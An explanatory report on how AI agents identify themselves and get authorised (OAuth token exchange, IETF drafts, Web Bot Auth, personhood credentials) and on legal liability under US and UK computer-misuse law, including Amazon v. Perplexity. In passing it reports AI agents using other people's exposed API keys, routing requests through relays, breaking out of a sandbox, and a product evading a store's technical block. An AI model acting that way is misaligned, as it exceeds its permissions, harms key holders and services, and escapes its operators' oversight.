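The outer actor is the current caller, and the inner one is the agent that called it. The standard requires services to base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. A calendar service that has blocked assistant-7 might therefore still admit scheduler-3 working on assistant-7's behalf, unless the authorisation server refuses the exchange.

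scheduler-3 only needs to know when Dana is busy, so its token should permit less than the first one did. The standard leaves this to the server's policy. Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, proposes rules for narrowing an agent's authority at each exchange, with every token bound to one service and one key. NIST also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry the terms of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents.

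Agents that negotiate in ordinary language are harder to limit. South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* describes a project management agent that passes a request for financial data, along with the user's limits, to an accounting agent. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation in structured form, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the project management agent approves it, and it goes into a log. The arrangement works only if the accounting agent's operator enforces the limits, and South and colleagues call such reliance on third parties "a critical point of failure".

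Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, opposes banning agents from passing on any of their authority. A service would also find such a ban hard to enforce, since assistant-7 could fetch the entries itself and send them to scheduler-3.

### Drafts at the IETF

In step 2, Dana approved the company's software and may never have seen the name assistant-7. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed adding a parameter, "requested_agent", to the link that opens the consent screen, so that users would explicitly approve a particular agent. The last revision, by Thilina and Dissanayaka (August 2025), calls the parameter "requested_actor". The draft has since expired, but this doesn't mean that the IETF rejected the idea, because IETF drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews them.

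Several later drafts address similar problems. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), submitted to the IETF in March, combines OAuth with WIMSE, a design for giving running programs their own identities, without defining a new protocol. Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines several OAuth extensions to cover identity across organisations, evidence of the user's consent and chains of agents. Like Kumar's, these drafts are individual submissions, which anyone can make, so they show considerable interest but not yet agreement.

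The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is further along. It lets one application access another through the login provider that a company uses for both. Suppose Dana's employer runs an assistant and pays for the calendar service. Dana signs in to the assistant through her employer's login provider. The assistant requests a signed statement about Dana from the provider, addressed to the calendar's authorisation server. If the employer's policy allows the connection, the provider issues the statement, and the assistant exchanges it for an access token. Dana doesn't have to approve the connection, because her employer already has.

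In May 2026, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page listed version 04 of this grant among the OAuth working group's documents. The group had therefore taken it on, but it was not yet a standard.

### A delegation that the user signs

In the calendar example, the service relies on the authorisation server's word that Dana agreed. South and colleagues would have her sign the permission herself, using three tokens:

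- The user's ID token is the kind that login providers already issue. It identifies Dana.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include its documentation, abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token contains references to the other two, the agent's permissions and an expiry time. Dana signs it.

A service that trusts the login provider can check that both identities are valid and that Dana's signature links them. South and colleagues think the agent's limitations matter too. In their example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records and misses a specialist's video assessment. With information about this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

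Few people would write precise permissions by hand, so an AI model would translate a plain request into formal rules for the user to check. The request might be to let an agent work on one project's folders but not the financial ones. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss translation errors, especially in long sets of rules. It also matters where Dana keeps her signing key, because an agent on her laptop that can use the key could sign its own permission.

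Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, similarly proposes extending OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, with claims for an agent's identity and chain of delegation. The proposal also covers attestation, which is evidence about the software an agent is running.

### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth puts the identification in the request instead of the token. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

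1. The agent's provider creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address in a header called Signature-Agent.
3. The receiving service fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it fetched earlier.
4. If the signature matches, the service can apply its rules for that address, such as a rate limit.

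The added headers might look like this, with invented values:

```
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
  created=1796652131;expires=1796652191;
  keyid="demo-k7Rw";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:ZGVtbw==:
```

Unlike a name in the User-Agent header, this name is hard to forge, and the service doesn't need a prior agreement with the agent's provider. If the keys are in the standard location on a website, that also shows that the domain's owner vouches for them.

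A valid signature does not show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. Meunier and Major do not cover delegation. If assistant-7 sends a signed request with Dana's token, the service learns that a holder of agents.example's key sent it, but not whether Dana agreed.

A signature like the one above also covers the server's name but not the action, so anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same server until it expires. Meunier and Major let agents sign the method and address as well, and recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare recommends about a minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blog post about the protocol.

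According to the same post, the working group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. The group's version replaced an individual draft by Meunier and Major that was last revised in August, and it was still numbered 00 in September.

The proposals answer the three questions on different people's word:

| | Is the request automated? | Which agent made it? | Who authorised it? | Whose word the service must trust |
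|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Only if the issuer marks the actor as software | The actor named in the token | The account holder, within the scope | The authorisation server |
| Identity assertion grant | Not by itself | The application, but not necessarily the agent inside it | The employer, for a named employee | The employer's login provider |
| South and colleagues' three tokens | Yes | The agent in the agent-ID token | The user who signed | The login provider, and the user's control of the signing key |
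| Web Bot Auth | Probably, since the signer presents itself as a bot | Whichever agent or group of agents uses the published key | No answer | Whoever controls the web address |

### The OpenID Foundation and NIST

South's 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation mainly addresses the second and third questions. WorkOS, which sells login software, supported the work with the author's time. The foundation's group on AI and identity describes the paper as a call to action, so the paper is better evidence of what is missing than of what services have installed. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agents expect detailed answers from access systems that are "still maturing".

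NIST wants to show that existing standards can work for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project in which companies would distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a user and record the agent's actions under its own identity. NIST plans to build examples with commercial products and publish a practical guide.

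The project starts with agents inside companies, where one organisation can issue the agent's credential, set its permissions and inspect its logs, so the service mostly has to trust its own company. Booth and colleagues leave out "external agents from untrusted sources", at least initially, and that category includes a stranger's agent with Dana's token.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November. The demonstration was still only planned then. In September, NIST (2026) had finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October.

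### Proof that a person is present

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that services ask callers to prove they are people, instead of asking agents to identify themselves.

A trusted institution, perhaps a government, would check that an applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. The person could then prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing their name. The person would have a different pseudonym on each website, and neither the issuer nor the websites could link the pseudonyms, even by pooling their records.

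The limit of one credential per person would help services that ration access. For example, if USGS required proof of personhood at sign-up, it could hold each person to one allowance, no matter how many keys they had.

A stranger's agent that finds a key would skip this check, just as it skips the CAPTCHA on the sign-up form. If the service required proof with every call, Dana's scripts would need to use her credential, and an agent on her computer could probably use it too. The service could require a fingerprint for each proof, but then Dana would have to be present for every call.

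Dana can also lend her credential to an agent on purpose. The website would receive a valid proof that a person holds the credential, even though no person chose to make the call. But a thousand agents using Dana's credential at one website would share one pseudonym and one allowance, so an operator who wanted a larger allowance would have to borrow or rent other people's credentials.

South and colleagues later combined the two approaches, so that a website meant for people could admit an agent if its delegation token led back to a verified person. Their example is Australia's age limit for social media. A platform that requires a face scan or an identity document to enforce it may shut out every agent, including one that an adult has asked to look up details about friends for an email. With a verified delegation, the platform could admit that agent without treating it as a person.

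### Agents that don't identify themselves

Honest agents can use any of these methods to identify themselves, but an agent with someone else's bearer token has no reason to. The agents that fetched FBI statistics used ordinary API keys, which worked without any label. Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth for honest clients that want services to recognise them, and they caution that a missing signature doesn't show whether a caller is a person or a program, or whether it is hiding anything.

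Labels would matter more if services refused or limited unlabelled access. But a service can't apply that rule only to agents, because it can't tell which unlabelled callers are agents. Dana's ordinary apps send unlabelled tokens too. To keep out a stranger's agent that has copied one of those tokens, the calendar service would have to restrict plain bearer tokens for everybody, including people who run their own scripts.

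The restriction can be partial. The calendar service could let plain tokens read entries but require a token with a named actor and a bound key for deletions. In Web Bot Auth, a server can answer an unsigned request with a 403 error and request a signature. api.data.gov could limit unsigned requests to 30 an hour, as it does for its public demonstration key, and keep the allowance of 1,000 an hour for signed ones. A dishonest operator could then set up a new web address and sign with that. The service would have to give unfamiliar addresses a low allowance too, which would slow down honest newcomers.

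Even voluntary labels can make misuse easier to find. In the earlier detection example, 60% of legitimate sessions were automated, and staff had to investigate about 1,380 alarms for each misuse found. Suppose 90% of those automated sessions had labels that the service could verify, and the detector skipped them. False alarms from automated sessions would fall from 119,988 to about 12,000, and staff would investigate about 179 alarms for each misuse found. This assumes that no misuse comes from labelled agents, but a detector that always skipped labelled sessions would give dishonest operators a good reason to obtain labels.

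The operator can also add the label without the agent's cooperation. If OpenAI's gateway had signed all the agents' requests that passed through it in May 2026, Hugging Face could have seen that calls from several users' accounts had the same signer. But the agents also sent requests through relays on Hugging Face. The gateway's signature would have reached the relay, but the relay's own request to Google would have been unsigned. In July, agents broke out of the sandbox altogether.

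Labels may also remove a reason for borrowing tokens. NIST argues that for consumers "the 'secure path' will also need to be the 'easy path'", or people will keep sharing credentials with agents. The agents that wanted crime statistics apparently could not fill out a sign-up form. If api.data.gov had accepted a signed request without a key, they could have fetched the same public data under their operator's name. South and colleagues suggest that websites could use robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, to direct agents to a separate entrance. Agents can ignore the file, but one that just wants the data may have no reason to.

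### Privacy and the power to admit agents

A login provider that confirms an agent's identity at every service can see which services the agent's user visits. South and colleagues warn that providers such as Google and Facebook could use this to build detailed profiles. One remedy is to give each service a different pseudonym for the same user. Another is to use digital credentials that the agent can present without contacting the provider each time, and that disclose only the facts a service needs. South and colleagues consider these credentials more private, but say they would need further work to match OpenID Connect's support for renewing and cancelling tokens.

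Web Bot Auth reduces anonymity by design. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to an individual, because services could use them to track that person, and recommend keys for a company or role. This advice is harder to follow for someone who runs their own agent. If Dana publishes a key on her personal website, every service that receives her agent's requests can link them to her. A large company's agent would sign her requests with the same key as other customers' requests. People who want privacy may therefore have to choose a large provider, which can see what they ask the agent to do.

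Employees of large companies are also writing the rules. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and *web-bot-auth* lists contributors from Cloudflare and Amazon on a companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026). The companion draft defines a file in which agents can state their identity, purpose and expected call rate.

The protocol is open to small developers, who can publish a key without anyone's permission. Websites can still refuse their agents, and may have commercial reasons to do so, as the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over a shopping agent suggests. Cloudflare makes such decisions for many websites at once. Its checks accept only one type of signature, although Meunier and Major's draft allows others, so a developer who chose a different type would go unrecognised at every site that relies on those checks. The draft lets each service decide which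 agents to trust and gives rejected developers no way to appeal.

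## Whose permission counts, and who answers for the agent's acts

When a shop turns away an AI agent, one of its own customers may have sent it, so the agent has the customer's permission but not the shop's. A statistics service may answer an agent that nobody has authorised because the agent found a working key. In either case, a valid token does not show that permission is missing.

### Three permissions

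When an agent acts through a person's API credential, the account holder might not have agreed to let the agent use it, the receiving service might not accept the agent as a caller, and the operator might not have told the agent to take that step.

Suppose Dana sends an agent to buy printer paper through her account at a shop whose terms forbid agents. Suppose also that a company asks its agent for crime figures, and the agent finds a researcher's API key on a web page and uses it at api.data.gov.

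| | Dana's shopping agent | The agent with a found key |
|---|---|---|
| Did the account holder agree? | Yes | No |
| Does the service permit it? | No | It offers the data to anyone who registers, but issued this key to the researcher |
| Did the operator ask for it? | Yes | It asked for the figures, but not for the use of anyone's key |
| Who has most reason to complain? | The shop | The researcher, whose name and allowance the agent used |

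### "Without authorization" in US law

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or goes beyond the access they have. It doesn't define "without authorization" or specify whose authorization counts.

Victims can also sue, but a civil claim requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. A researcher who lost part of a free hourly allowance would be unlikely to lose that much.

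In July 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided two cases about borrowed access. One was its second decision in *United States v. Nosal*. David Nosal had left a recruitment firm to compete with it, and the firm had cancelled his login. His associates then copied the firm's data using the password of his former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to this. The majority held that the associates had no authorisation, because the firm had withdrawn it and an employee couldn't restore it by lending her password. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented because he feared this reasoning would criminalise people for sharing passwords with their families. He would have accepted permission from either the computer's owner or a legitimate account holder.

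*Facebook v. Power Ventures* came a week later. Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and it sent promotional messages through its users' Facebook accounts with their consent. The court thought this consent might have been enough at first, but not after Facebook sent Power a written demand to stop and Power switched network addresses to keep going. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box, since the bank can still ban that person from the building. But they also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. On that reasoning, the shop's general ban on agents would not make Dana's agent unlawful, but continuing to use it after a direct demand to its operator might be.

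The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that people exceed their access if they take information from areas closed to them, but not if they take permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court called this a question of whether the gates are "up or down". It left open whether contract terms can count as gates or only technical barriers do. If Dana's agent uses a token that permits deletions and deletes the wrong meeting, it probably hasn't passed a closed gate, even though she never wanted the deletion.

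The account holders in both 2016 cases had agreed to the use of their credentials, but the researcher whose key the agent found had not. The service had issued the key to her, not to the agent's operator, so the operator would probably fail even Reinhardt's test. The operator's best defence is that the data was open. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that copying publicly available data is not access "without authorization", and requiring a free key restricts access very little. Still, api.data.gov does require a key, and the agent used another person's.

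A defendant who defeats a hacking claim may still be liable for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray note that the district court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before suing Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote in a letter dated 31 October 2025 that Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, but had then sent them in without telling Amazon. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon also alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet to evade it.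 Perplexity also declined to give the assistant a User-Agent name that Amazon could recognise and block. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Perplexity argues that the assistant belongs to the shopper. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Perplexity told customers their Amazon credentials stay on their own devices and accused Amazon of caring more about showing them advertisements.

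On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. In the order, quoted by Courthouse News, she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on *Power Ventures*. The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction eight days after she granted it.

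At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, as Stockopedia reported. The judges did not adopt that picture. On 4 August they set the injunction aside, for these reasons:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool.
2. To access a computer means to enter it. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon.
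3. The user, therefore, accesses Amazon's computers, and Perplexity does not.

Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law also failed. That law defines access more broadly, but the judges still considered which person caused the access. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution for using an agent.

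Because the court found no access by Perplexity, it did not have to choose between the user's permission and Amazon's. It also kept the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service.

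The judges relied on a brief from EFF, a digital rights group, for their account of the technology, and EFF welcomed the decision as legally and technically sound. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article what the decision means for users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon against its wishes, Amazon might sue them instead.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The hacking claim could revive if the evidence changes the court's view of which computers contacted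 Amazon. At the start of December 2026, the amended complaint was the latest reported step, and the case had no final judgment.

Amazon has also begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent. Shoppers who sent it to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says the credentials go into secure storage and that the agent uses them without seeing them, much like the brokers that keep keys away from agents. This addresses the worry about leaks, but Amazon still hasn't given Muse permission to use the store.

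The August ruling offers less protection to agents that use API tokens than to Comet. Comet sends its requests from the shopper's computer, whereas many agents run on their operator's servers and call the receiving service directly. Ropes & Gray warn that this design may lead to a different result. An operator that keeps calling after a service has told it to stop would closely resemble Power.

### The same questions in Britain

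Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control that kind of access and lacks consent from someone who is.

The British Act is therefore more explicit about whose permission counts. Dana can consent for her shopping agent only if she is entitled to control that kind of access to the shop's computers, and the shop would say she isn't. The words "causes a computer to perform any function" might also cover a company that sends instructions to a user's browser, although similar wording in California's law didn't help Amazon.

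Knowledge is the harder element for a prosecutor to prove. After a letter like Amazon's, a company could hardly claim that it didn't know the shop's position, but a company whose agent picks up a stranger's key overnight may not know until somebody reads the logs.

### When no person chose to use the token

During the June hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not have to answer because shoppers had told Comet what to do. But in the exposed-key cases, OpenAI's agents chose the keys themselves, and the company says nobody intended the intrusion at Hugging Face.

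If an agent is a tool, its written reasoning doesn't legally count as a guilty mind, even when it includes a description of the plan as "arguably unauthorized". A prosecutor would have to show that the company or its staff had intent. It stretches the word "intends" a long way to argue that whoever sets a goal intends whatever the agent does to reach it. For example, a person who asks for crime figures has not chosen to use a particular researcher's key.

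The argument gets stronger once the operator has had a warning. If a company learns that its agents use API keys they find, and runs the agents again with no new safeguards, it has knowingly accepted the risk. That is close to recklessness, which may still fall short of the intentional access that the CFAA requires.

Negligence fits these facts better, because the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to use the key, only that the operator failed to take reasonable care. Evidence about earlier alerts would matter, such as the one in June 2026 after which OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test could continue. But the claimant must also prove a loss that the law recognises, and a few hundred free API calls may not amount to one.

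### Who might bear the responsibility

Wherever lawmakers and courts have addressed who is responsible for an AI system's acts, they treat the system as an object, like a car or a dog, so someone else has to answer for the harm it causes.

API terms usually make the account holder responsible. GitHub holds users responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. Amazon's cloud services agreement has long made customers responsible for activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless Amazon's own breach of the agreement caused it. Under Google's general API terms, developers must keep keys confidential and out of open-source projects. The case for such rules is that only the holder can decide where to put a key, and a provider can't investigate every claim that "it wasn't me".

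Those terms determine who pays the provider's bill. They don't give a stranger permission to use the key or prevent the holder from suing the operator. Not every holder is careless, either. Salesloft's customers had published nothing, and some website owners had followed security advice, but their packaging software exposed the key.

The operator chose the task, gave the agent its internet access, holds the records of what it did and benefits from the work. But an operator may be one person who typed an ordinary request into a product and could not have predicted what the model would do. Such a person has a much better excuse than a company running thousands of agents with their safeguards off.

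A model's developer can reduce the use of found keys for all its customers at once, and its training may have caused the habit. There is some precedent for holding a supplier responsible. Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, whose software ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats. But a developer can't control an operator who removes the developer's safeguards or runs a downloaded model. OpenAI was both developer and operator in its own cases, so it can't shift the blame from one role to the other.

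One argument for making the receiving service pay for unauthorised use is that it chose to accept a bearer token, perhaps one that never expires. US credit card law offers a model. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, which gives card companies a reason to invest in detecting fraud. No such cap protects someone with an API key. However, bearer tokens are normal practice in the industry, and a free statistics service made liable for them could stop offering the public free keys.

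When an agent uses a key it found, the operator has the weakest excuse, because only the operator could have stopped the agent and read its reasoning. The key's holder may not know that the key is public. A paid service that issues keys without expiry dates should arguably also bear part of the loss, since it can change that default. When a user sends an agent to a site that forbids agents, the case against the operator depends on how clearly the site forbids them and whether the operator disguised the agent.

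### Who must be told

Data breach laws mostly place the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives that organisation 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If a stranger's agent read Dana's calendar with her token, the calendar service would have this duty. But its log shows only Dana, so the 72 hours may not start until the agent's operator tells the service what happened.

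Other duties depend on how serious the incident is. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after judging it material to investors. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models set a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to the state, but defined these mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk. An agent that fetches public crime figures with a researcher's key would probably trigger none of these rules, but she still needs to know so that she can cancel the key.

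In September 2026 OpenAI voluntarily promised to publish reports on incidents involving its agents, which fills part of this gap. The researcher still might not learn that a report concerns her, because a public report can't safely include a working key and she may not recognise herself in a general description.

An operator could protect the key's owner by sending the key privately to the service that issued it, as GitHub does with the keys it finds. The service could then cancel the key at once and notify the owner at the address on file, before anyone works out who is liable.
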